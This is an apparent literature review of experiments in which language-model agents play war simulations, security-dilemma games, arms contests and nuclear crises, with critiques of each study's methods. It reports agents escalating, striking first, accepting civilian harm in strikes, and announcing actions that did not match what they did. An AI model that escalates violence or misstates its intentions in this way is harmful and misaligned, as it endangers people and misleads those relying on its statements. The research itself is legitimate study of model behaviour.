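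Hua and colleagues then ran three games with GPT-4 in which they replaced the trigger with a statement that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened. The countries still formed two alliances and began to mobilize. Germany and Austria-Hungary were among the first to mobilize, in the second or third round. Russia and France followed in the fourth, and the remaining four countries in the fifth. No country declared war. Hua and colleagues compare the outcome to a cold war.

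This sequence looks more like a reaction than anything in Rivera and colleagues' data, since Russia and France mobilized after their rivals did. But the game records mobilization only as yes or no, and countries cannot demobilize. If each country had a 50% chance of mobilizing in every round, regardless of the others, 97% would have mobilized by the end of round five. Germany's aggressive profile could explain why it mobilized early. A clearer test would prevent Germany and Austria-Hungary from mobilizing and check whether France and Russia still did.

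Hua and colleagues came close to such a test when they changed how strong the countries were. They cut Germany's army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000 and its navy to about a third of its size, and they tripled France's forces. Germany still entered the war in round four on average, as it did before, and France was no more willing to declare war. A version that also stated how the forces ranked in the world gave the same result. The models may have given little weight to the numbers and mostly followed the alliances and old hostilities in the profiles. If so, they would react only weakly to a rival's arms.

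The evidence is thin, however. One version was run three times, and Germany entered the war in round two, round three and round seven. With that much variation, a few games can't rule out a substantial effect. The experiment also measured decisions to go to war rather than decisions to mobilize, and a government might respond to a stronger rival by mobilizing sooner without going to war.

Britain's instructions included a reaction coefficient, a policy of building two warships for each one built by its German rival. But the agents had no action for building ships, so this rule couldn't produce a naval race. If a future simulation kept such a policy and let agents build ships, a resulting race would show that the model follows instructions rather than that it tends to race.

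The models may also have recognized 1914 behind the disguised names. To check this, Hua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 108 examples from an invented history in which the First World War never happened. The simulated war still broke out, which is evidence against simple recall, but only for GPT-3.5. Its wars already made little sense, with Britain sometimes fighting France. The orderly mobilizations came from GPT-4, which didn't receive this training.

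### Later models

Reruns of the 2024 simulation have mostly measured things other than arming. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral games with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate faster than the original five because it had less safety training. Its escalation score averaged 6.37, above those of Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat but well below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and reached 11.1 on the last day. Elbaum and Panter mainly tested whether different instructions and settings would reduce escalation. Two of their changes cut posturing, the category that includes enlarging the army, by more than 40%. Posturing also includes alliances and sharing intelligence, and they don't report military capacity, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was in arms.

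In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the design to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and ran 90 games. The agents chose which targets to attack, and all three models sometimes attacked civilian ones. On a scale built for the study, the average civilian harm they accepted per strike rose from 16.5 early in the games to 27.7 late in the games. So newer models can still become more violent as a game goes on, but these results don't show whether they also build up arms.

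For models of late 2025 and early 2026, the most relevant evidence comes from single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented situations. In 25 of these, the country had to decide whether to pursue nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ERNIE 4.5 advised against it every time. GLM-4.7, which recommended the weapons most often, still advised against them in 99% of its answers.

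The same models were much less likely to support agreements to limit weapons. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate with such agreements in 72% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for ERNIE 4.5. A model that would never start a nuclear program might therefore still refuse to limit an existing one, so a simulation could produce a buildup if its nations start out armed but not if they start out unarmed.

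Part of this reluctance came from giving the models only two answers, to cooperate or not. In a small sample of arms control questions, Jensen and colleagues also let the models reject both. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A government that limits its arms only if its rival does the same is reacting to its rival. But each scenario was a single question, so the models never had to respond to a rival that had kept or broken its side of the bargain.

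## Do models follow the logic of the security dilemma?

The simulated nations had dozens of options and long histories, so it is hard to tell what they were responding to. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by the political scientist Maxim Chupilkin, uses a much simpler game in which players can only attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. This can't show an arms race, but it can show whether models attack first when they can't be sure of each other.

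### One game, four versions

In the baseline version, two copies of the same model choose at the same time. They are told how the four outcomes rank, from best to worst: attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. They aren't told that the game will stop after ten rounds if nobody attacks.

Chupilkin then changed one condition at a time. One version added a third player, one told both players that there would be exactly ten rounds, and one let them post public messages. Four models played 20 games of each version, 320 in all. This table shows the percentage that ended in war:

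| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Public messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

Adding a third player made war more common, as Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect, and letting players exchange messages made it less common. When players knew when the game would end, every game led to war. But for GPT-5, the effects of the third player and of messages were each a difference of only one game, or 5 points. The choice of model mattered more than most of these changes, since peace in the baseline game seems likely with Sonnet but very unlikely with GPT-5.

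The timing and form of the wars say more about what happened:

| | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 52 | 65 | 80 | 34 |
| Wars that began in round 1 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 33 |
| Wars with more than one attacker | 27 (52%) | 51 (78%) | 52 (65%) | 7 (21%) |
| Players who attacked | 49% | 62% | 83% | 26% |

Only one of the 29 baseline games that got past the first round ended in war. All the other baseline wars happened in round 1, when neither side could be responding to anything the other had done. These wars therefore reflect how each model was inclined to open the game, not a spiral of the kind Jervis described.

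The share of simultaneous attacks fits this reading. If two copies of GPT-5 Mini each independently attack half the time in round 1, 75% of their games will end in war, which matches the observed rate. The same calculation for all the models predicts about 26 baseline wars with two attackers, and there were 27.

The high war rate also depends on the rule that one attack ends the game. If each player had only a 5% chance of attacking in each round, 64% of ten-round games would still end in war. But those wars would be spread over the ten rounds, so the concentration of wars in round 1 shows that the models were quick to attack.

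### Fear or greed?

Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but in any single round its payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, not an assurance game, so a player does best to attack even when certain that the other will not. When GPT-5 faced two rivals, it gave both gain and safety as motives in one sentence, writing that attacking "gives my best outcome" if they do nothing and "avoids my worst" if either attacks. The experiments on preemptive strikes avoided this ambiguity by making attacks costly for the attacker, so people could gain only safety from them.

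Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in this game. If payoffs add up over the rounds, an attacker gives up all the later rounds of peace. Sonnet reasoned this way, describing an attack as giving up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one, but the prompt doesn't state that payoffs add up. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to pursue immediate payoffs in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more. The same reminder might lower GPT-5's war rate.

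An experimenter could separate fear from greed by swapping the top two ranks, so that mutual restraint becomes the best outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test with single-round games. In it, 15 models played against copies of themselves in 1,535 invented scenarios about AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 assurance games. In one of the dilemmas, a defense minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

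Both copies cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the assurance games. Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs. The table gives the percentage of games in which both copies cooperated:

| Model | Dilemma, with story | Dilemma, payoffs only | Assurance game, with story | Assurance game, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
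| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 72 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 31 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 20 | 37 |

When these models are given only the payoffs, none of them cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, as theory predicts. In the assurance game, the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always cooperate. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often don't, even though mutual cooperation is the best result for both sides, so caution about the other player seems to be enough to stop them. By analogy, some of GPT-5's attacks in Chupilkin's game probably came from fear, but the two experiments used different versions of the model and different games.

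With stories added to the payoffs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the dilemma than in the assurance game, the reverse of what theory predicts. Chupilkin's prompt is close to the payoffs-only version, since it contains no countries, history or consequences, so a model that attacks there might still accept limits on its weapons in a detailed simulation. Even so, Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's baseline, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 never achieved mutual cooperation in the payoffs-only, single-round dilemma. Repetition may explain the difference.

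A model that shows restraint with a copy of itself may not do so with other partners. When Cobben and colleagues paired Claude Opus 4.5 with each of the other models, its rate of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 44 percentage points lower than with its own copy.

### What a third player adds

War was more common with three players partly because there was one more player who might attack. If every model had kept its baseline rate of attack, the share of games ending in war would have risen from 65% to about 71%. It rose to 81.3%, so individual players must also have become more aggressive. The second table confirms this, as 62% of players attacked instead of 49%. In human contests, however, people hardly changed their own spending when they had more rivals.

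Sonnet accounts for most of the rise in wars beyond what adding a third player would produce by arithmetic alone. It never attacked when it had only one rival, but 6 of its 20 three-player games ended in war. Its notes suggest that some of these wars had little to do with the third player. In round 10, Sonnet called the round a "natural focal point" for ending cooperation, although nobody had told it how long the game would last. It may have guessed that the game would end on a round number.

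The experiment also covers only a small part of the dispute about polarity. An attack in this game has no particular target, and players can't form alliances. They therefore can't combine against a weaker power or misjudge who will side with whom, the dangers that worried Mearsheimer and Waltz. Deutsch and Singer expected a quarrel with one rival to distract a state from another, which can't happen here either.

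### Messages that nobody had read

Chupilkin concludes that messages reduce conflict by letting players signal and build trust. The messages make this plausible. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" a round in advance, and Sonnet praised the "perfect cooperation" of earlier rounds. Other messages were blunt. One GPT-5 player announced that attacking was the better choice whatever its rival did and that it was attacking immediately.

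However, players made their round 1 choices before they could read any of each other's messages, and the whole difference arose in that round. There were 51 first-round wars without messages and 33 with them, and each version had one later war. Reading each other's messages therefore can't explain the drop. Knowing that a public channel existed, or having to write a statement for the other side to read, must have changed the models' first moves. Chupilkin could test this by having players write messages that are never shown to the other side.

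In human contests, players who could talk usually agreed to spend almost nothing, but they could read each other's messages before choosing. Cobben and colleagues found that a reassuring message can also backfire in the game of chicken, where two sides head for a collision and each wants the other to swerve. Models told in a message that the other side would swerve often went straight ahead. Both sides received the same kind of message, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%.

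### A known end, and what the textbook answer assumes

Theory seems to succeed most clearly when the final round is known. Gemini wrote that it would "use backward induction", worked back from round 10 and concluded that it should attack at once. GPT-5 gave a shorter version of the same argument. Sonnet, which had never attacked in the baseline, ended up at war in all 20 games.

But the textbook argument doesn't automatically apply to this game. Call the payoffs T for attacking alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual attack, and suppose that they add up over the rounds. Both players attack in round 10 and get P. In round 9, a player who expects the other to hold back has two options:

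- attack now and get T, after which the game is over
- wait and get R now and P in round 10

An attack ends the game, so waiting in round 9 is better than attacking only if R + P is greater than T. If the payoffs are 5 for attacking alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R), 1 for mutual attack (P) and 0 for being the only victim, waiting yields 4 and attacking yields 5. Both players therefore attack in round 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they attack in round 1. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, waiting yields 5 and attacking yields 4, so peace until round 10 is an equilibrium. In an ordinary repeated dilemma, play continues after an attack, so the attacker would also get P in round 10, and attacking in round 9 would always yield more.

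Both sets of numbers fit the ranking in the prompt. Gemini's conclusion that attacking from the start was the only solution is therefore correct for the ordinary repeated dilemma but not necessarily for the game it was playing. This suggests the models may have matched the prompt to a famous problem and repeated its standard answer. A good test would give them the second set of numbers and tell them that payoffs add up across rounds. A model that works through the problem should conclude that peace can last until the final round, although attacking immediately would still make sense if it predicted that the other side would do the same.

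The collapse also came faster than in human play. Jung and colleagues cite experiments in which people stop cooperating as the end of a repeated dilemma approaches, and the peaceful pairs in the production game of Lacomba and colleagues stayed peaceful until the last round. Among the models, 60 of 80 games ended in round 1 and only one lasted until round 10. People also differ from one another, and Jung and colleagues point to evidence that a few people who keep cooperating after a partner has betrayed them can sustain cooperation in a whole group. Two copies of one model include no such cooperators unless the model itself tends to keep cooperating after a betrayal.

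Smaller models fail in a different way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated less when it knew that a game had a fixed end, but its cooperation did not drop in the last round. Models smaller than this played the same way whether or not they knew about the fixed end. The 32-billion-parameter model apparently associated a fixed end with less cooperative play, without reasoning backward from the last round. Chupilkin's models may have done something similar, but associated a fixed end with attacking immediately.

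### When the end is a matter of chance

Theory makes a sharper prediction if players know the chance that each round will be the last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of this kind with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The threat of permanent retaliation can then sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Cooperation should therefore be possible when each round has a 10% or 25% chance of being the last, but not when the chance is 75%. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated:

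| Chance that a round is the last | Can cooperation last, in theory? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved as theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini was most trusting when it had the least reason to be. In the 75% tournament, its reasoning was that cooperating "could foster trust", although most matches ended after one round.

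Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such results show reasoning rather than recall, because the games ended at random and the models faced unfamiliar opponents. This is only partly convincing, since defecting when a game is likely to end soon is standard textbook advice. But GPT-4o mini had presumably seen the same advice and did the opposite, so knowing the textbook answer doesn't determine how a model plays. The evidence is also limited because each tournament ran only once.

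Models can be very cooperative when the end of a game is completely hidden from them. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds. An earlier version of that study wrongly compared the players with the backward-induction prediction, which applies only if players know when the game will end.

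Even a close match with human averages can be misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tested nine models in a networked prisoner's dilemma that a large group of people had already played. The best-matching model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilization, but the resemblance was uneven at finer levels of behavior.

### When successful agents spread

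In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, players with above-average scores gained copies after each phase, and the others lost copies. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. A population can therefore become hostile without any model changing its behavior, if users keep replacing the agents that lose.

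Selection can also favor cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The strategies then competed in populations of 12 until only one attitude was left. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two.

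This advantage was fragile. When Zúñiga Bolívar flipped 10% of moves at random, the cooperative attitude's share of wins in its best case fell from 70% to 42%. A flipped move is like a false report that a rival has armed, because it sets off retaliation against someone who meant to cooperate. When two thirds of the population also started out aggressive, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, roughly in line with its initial share of the population.

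Large groups of agents do worse than small ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 2026) had three current models write selfish or public-spirited strategies for games in which many players share a resource or a common risk. Simulated users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. Groups of four ended up with between 57% and 91% of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell to between 4% and 23%.

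A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that others copy them, but a group of 64 almost never does. Retaliation is also harder than in a two-player match, where a cooperator can punish the player who cheated it. In these larger games, players saw only how many others had cooperated, so anyone who retaliated hurt the whole group. A nation that arms against one rival in a crowded region has a similar problem if its other neighbors feel threatened too.

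The first version of Willis and colleagues' study, from February 2026, reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The revised version compares only current models and no longer makes that claim. Zúñiga Bolívar's results give the claim little support. With equal starting numbers and no random flips, the cooperative attitude won 38% to 53% of the time with GPT-4o and 45% to 70% with the newer GPT-5.4 Mini. With Claude, it won 42% to 51% of the time with Sonnet 3.5 and 39% to 49% with Sonnet 4.6. The company that made a model predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did.

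## How much do models spend on arms when they could produce instead?

Nations in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues could enlarge their armies while giving up almost nothing, so the agents hardly had to choose between arming and producing. In a few other simulations, agents do have to give something up when they arm or fight. None of these studies calculates the equilibrium under its rules, so it is easier to describe what the agents did than to judge whether they armed too much.

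### Industry, arms and a shared biosphere

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini play a game with colored blocks. Each agent starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 military blocks. Every turn, it uses its industry to build more blocks and may attack one of its roughly five neighbors. A game lasts up to 40 turns.

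Building arms slows an agent's growth, because industry that builds arms in a given turn can't also build more industry. Arms can also harm a shared stock called the biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The biosphere shrinks each turn with the number of polluting blocks and with any military blocks an agent holds beyond its number of clean blocks. An agent with 10 clean blocks can therefore hold 10 military blocks without harming the biosphere. All 20 agents share the damage from any military blocks beyond that, so each has a reason to arm more than is good for the group.

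An attack succeeds if the attacker has more military blocks than its target. Each side then loses as many military blocks as the target had, and the attacker seizes up to one block of industry for each military block it has left. With 8 military blocks against 5, both sides lose 5 and the attacker takes up to 3 blocks of industry, which is a net loss if arms and industry are equally hard to build. The attacker gains more blocks than it loses only if it has more than twice as many military blocks as its target, so the best targets are neighbors that are nearly unarmed.

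Agents could see their neighbors' blocks in half of the first 96 games, and they attacked almost three times as often in those games as in the rest. This matches the rocket game with people, in which hiding the weapons prevented most strikes. Agents rarely attacked when the blocks were hidden, but 39 of those 48 games still ended with the biosphere exhausted.

Yet more groups survived when there was more fighting. The share of games in which several agents reached the end roughly doubled, and an average of 22.6% of the biosphere remained, compared with 3.5%. This may be because attacks destroy arms on both sides, and excess arms wear down the biosphere. Bhandary and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran each combination of settings only once. Seeing their neighbors may also have changed what the agents built.

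In later games, all agents could see their neighbors, and in most of these games they also announced whom they would attack next:

| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per game | 303 | 334 |
| Games in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Games in which several agents reached the end | 60% | 88% |
| Share of agents that survived | 65% | 35% |

Agents attacked often with or without announcements. Twenty agents have at most 800 chances to attack in 40 turns, so they used at least 38% of their chances without announcements and at least 42% with announcements. Announcements raised the group's chance of survival, but not any particular agent's.

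Even when nobody had told the agents that they could lie, 44% of their announcements did not match what they did next. This rose to 65% when they had permission to lie. In most mismatches, an agent announced an attack and then did nothing or attacked someone else. Agents almost never promised peace and then attacked. Bhandary and colleagues count all mismatches as lies, but an agent might have dropped its plan because the target had armed in the meantime, which would be deterrence.

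Bhandary and colleagues also deliberately misled the agents by telling them that clean industry could regenerate the biosphere, when it could only slow the losses. An agent that armed heavily may have believed it could repair the damage later, and any industry it devoted to repairs was wasted. The collapses therefore don't show that agents knowingly preferred arms to survival. In another experiment, the agents learned each turn how much of the biosphere was left. With a small initial stock, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per game, but the biosphere still ran out every time. With a large initial stock, the share remaining at the end fell from 73% to 57%, although the study's abstract reports that the information reduced depletion.

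The main results cover attacks, survival and the biosphere, but not how much of their capacity the agents spent on arms. Bhandary and colleagues provide an indirect clue by also simulating simpler agents that devote fixed shares of their industry to each kind of block, whatever their neighbors do. They drew these shares at random and selected the 1% of runs closest to the language models' block totals and attack rates. Those runs reproduced some of the overall trends, but not how the language models changed when they could make announcements or track reputations.

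These simpler agents never arm in response to a neighbor's arming. If they can match the models' military totals, those totals are not evidence of an arms race. The match is only suggestive, because it covers arms, industry, the biosphere and attacks together, and the fit for arms alone may be worse.

Bertolotti and others had already used the same game with language models in 2025. Bhandary and colleagues cite that work as an example of pacifist behavior, but GPT-5-mini showed little pacifism once it could see its neighbors.

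### From anarchy to order

In one simulation from *MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026), agents used about 23% of their resources on conflict under anarchy and less than 10% once leaders had emerged. *MASS* presents a system that writes social science papers and runs its own simulations to supply the data. This simulation examined the claim that states can form only through conflict. Up to 200 agents live in a closed prehistoric landscape, where weapons progress from stone to bronze to iron and the decisiveness parameter m rises.

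Liu and Xiong conclude that this agrees with theory. They cite a 2024 paper by Zhongyuan Han, which predicts arms spending of 30% to 45% under anarchy and less than 10% under a hierarchy. The result under a hierarchy fits, but the 23% under anarchy is well below the predicted range, so by this measure the models dampened conflict.

Hirshleifer's formula for anarchy, f = m(N − 1)/(N − m), gives these shares of resources spent on fighting:

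| Decisiveness m | 2 contestants | 200 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 29% | 45% |
| 0.76 | 61% | 76% |
| 0.86 | 75% | 86% |

With 200 contestants, Hirshleifer's formula gives a share of resources spent on fighting that is almost exactly m, the decisiveness of weapons. The cited range of 30% to 45% therefore matches the formula only while m is between about 0.30 and 0.45. But in the prediction that Liu and Xiong cite, leaders emerge at m = 0.76, and in their simulation leaders emerged at 0.86. Anarchy should thus last long enough for fighting to absorb most resources. The cited range could be an average over the whole period, since the formula gives a mean of 38% if m rises evenly from zero to 0.76. But the share should still climb as weapons become more decisive, and Liu and Xiong describe it as fluctuating around 23%.

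The agreement on leaders is weak evidence because Liu and Xiong steered the simulation toward its theme. Their system plans a path for the agents that follows the research question, and rewrites the agents' initial memories to fit that path. The rules allowed a government to be imposed only by violence, which comes close to assuming the claim being tested. Another rule made agents less willing to fight in the round after a failed interaction, which could explain some of the decline in conflict. The agents also seemed to know the planned path. One wrote that its alliance "supported the Bronze Soldier Stage", and according to another passage, limiting conflict spending to 8.8% of resources "advances hierarchy".

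Liu and Xiong also judged versions of the simulation to be more reliable the more closely they matched the theory. A simulation built this way can illustrate a theory but can hardly confirm it. The 23% figure is more informative because it did not match the theory, although it may reflect the simulation's rules as much as the models' behavior.

An earlier simulation also moved from conflict to order. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents would submit to a ruler for security, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued people would. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Each day, an agent can farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or submit. If it submits, the robber becomes its permanent superior and is supposed to protect it.

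In all four baseline games, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. Dai and colleagues report these averages over 85 games, which include variations on the baseline:

| Share of actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

An agent that robs another misses a day of farming or trade. A harvest is the amount of land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average, enough for five days. Hunger therefore can't explain much of the early robbery. The agents' instructions to be self-centered and to want status are a more likely cause.

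The rules also made order hard to reverse. Submission was permanent, an agent's followers submitted along with it, and nobody could resist a superior. As long as agents sometimes submitted, power tended to become concentrated among fewer of them. The amount of fighting also depended on a technical setting that restricts a model to its most probable answers. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model strongly, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. The agents had no arms to accumulate, so the decline in attacks is not evidence of disarmament.

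### Contests for a prize

A pure contest would be a cleaner test of overspending, because the theory gives an exact prediction and people are known to exceed it. But the review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published comparison of language models and people in Tullock contests or in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder wins. None appears to have come out since.

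Two studies come close to answering this question. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including an all-pay auction. Its main results combine the competitive games into one index, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.38 across models, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. If the all-pay auction follows this pattern, overspending may depend less on the choice of model than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma does.

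In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people compete for a prize of 100 points by raising their bids in steps of 5. Both players paid what they had bid. Someone who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by raising to 105 and winning, so bids can rise far above 100. The median pair stopped at an average of 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than 100.

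About two thirds of these pairs included a machine, which was a neural network trained on the bids of 206 human pairs, not a language model. Both players finished ahead in 14.9% of all-human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with a machine. Ferraz and Houf suggest that the networks had too few examples to learn to make peace, since only 28 of the 206 training pairs had ended with both players ahead. A system trained on human conflict may therefore learn to fight more easily than to make peace, because peace is rarer in its data.

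Language models have played a version of this game, the dollar auction, in which two bidders compete for a dollar and both pay their bids. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, Broadley and Huang ran 50 games between GPT-3.5 agents. The agents rarely bid more than a dollar, but 20 games never finished, mostly because they kept talking without bidding. The instructions suggested that the agents might form agreements.

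The restraint looks less wise in some informal trials. When one of the researchers bid against it, ChatGPT raised its bid to about a dollar, then stopped and lost the whole amount, although one more bid could have recovered most of it. When the instructions instead told the agents to calculate their possible gains and losses, three of four games never began because one agent declined to bid.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) examined second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. People bid too much, while most of the models that departed from this strategy bid too little. This is a reason to expect models to overspend less than people in contests, but losers pay nothing in a second-price auction, so bidders don't face the pressure to keep spending that they would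 in a contest.

That pressure to recover past losses is also behind *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more money into a failing project, not taking hostile actions. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), o4-mini divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which it had already funded. It gave that division an average of $4.65 million when the division had done badly and $14.41 million when it had done well. People in the original experiment invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

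The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They stuck with the failing division in 46.2% of cases when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as peers. If this carried over to arms, a nation run by several models might find it harder to abandon a costly buildup than one run by a single model. But the published figures are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Barkett and colleagues also report these two percentages as the average shares of money that went to one division. They give an overall average of 48.7%, although the two groups would average about 73%.

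Pressure had a similar effect on a single model. Barkett and colleagues told the model that it had championed the failing division for two decades and that its job, stock options and child's tuition depended on the decision. The model then gave that division 69% of the money. Agents in military simulations also receive detailed roles and histories, which may make them less likely to abandon a failing strategy.

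Games between models and people have produced better evidence about skill than about spending. For *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) organized tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. This is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which commanders divide troops among battlefields. Unused trips were worth nothing, so players could divide their trips badly but could not overspend.

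People took all top ten places in both tournaments that included models. In the tournament with 207 strategies from each side, 27.1% of the models' strategies split the trips almost evenly, compared with 6.8% of the human ones. But many of the models were small or old. The published scores imply that the average human strategy earned about 238 points and the average model strategy about 175. The strongest models beat the human average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294 points, Grok 4 averaging 291 and GPT-5 averaging 277.

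### Firms that hold back

Competition between firms is a closer parallel to restraint in arming. In the Cournot model of a market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and more output from one firm lowers the price for all. Firms would earn more if they all produced less, but each can gain by producing more while the others hold back. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) added a second choice, investment that lowers a firm's costs.

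When two copies of GPT-4 competed as firms for 300 rounds, their investment stayed between 80% and 100% of the equilibrium level. This is weak evidence about whether they would overspend, because the rules capped investment at the equilibrium level. The firms were free to produce more than the equilibrium output, but they produced less, sometimes only half as much, which raised prices and usually profits.

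With five firms of different sizes, the four largest limited their output while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium output and profited from the high price. A small nation could similarly gain by arming while larger ones showed restraint.

Deshpande and Jacobson also matched GPT-4 against a program that chose the most profitable reply to the previous round's output. This program would take advantage of the higher price if GPT-4 cut its output. In all three runs, GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium instead of holding back. Nobody has run a similar test with scripted rivals for arms. As in the games of Cobben and colleagues, the model's restraint depended on whom it faced, so models that play only copies of themselves may arm less than they would against a rival that exploits restraint.

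## Do threats restrain nuclear powers run by models, or provoke them?

States often use threats to stop rivals from exploiting their restraint, but theorists disagree about what threats do. According to deterrence theory, a credible threat keeps the peace by making the rival hold back. According to Jervis's spiral model, the rival sees the threat as a sign of hostile intent and responds with its own threats. Both theories attribute wars to states misjudging what will make a rival comply, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The mistake is threatening a frightened rival in the spiral model and appeasing an aggressive one in deterrence theory.

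Threats can either provoke or restrain a rival, depending on the game. In an assurance game, a peaceful rival fights only if it fears attack, and a threat gives it a reason for that fear. In a game of chicken, a rival that believes the threat does best to back down. *Deterrence and Perception* adds that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is. In Baliga and Sjöström's later bargaining model, more destructive wars can make challenges more common, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid a fight.

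The most detailed evidence about language models comes from simulated crises in which nations can lose weapons in combat but cannot build new ones. These games can show whether models answer threats with threats, but not whether they would respond by building more weapons, or whether Intriligator and Brito were right that larger arsenals make both sides safer.

### A crisis with 30 possible steps

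Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 such games, with 329 turns in total, for *AI Arms and Influence*. He used three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. The two sides were fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

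Every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next action, publicly announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will really do. Both sides choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's announcement or action until the next turn. The 30 possible actions form a ladder from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Each action has a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only a verbal description of it.

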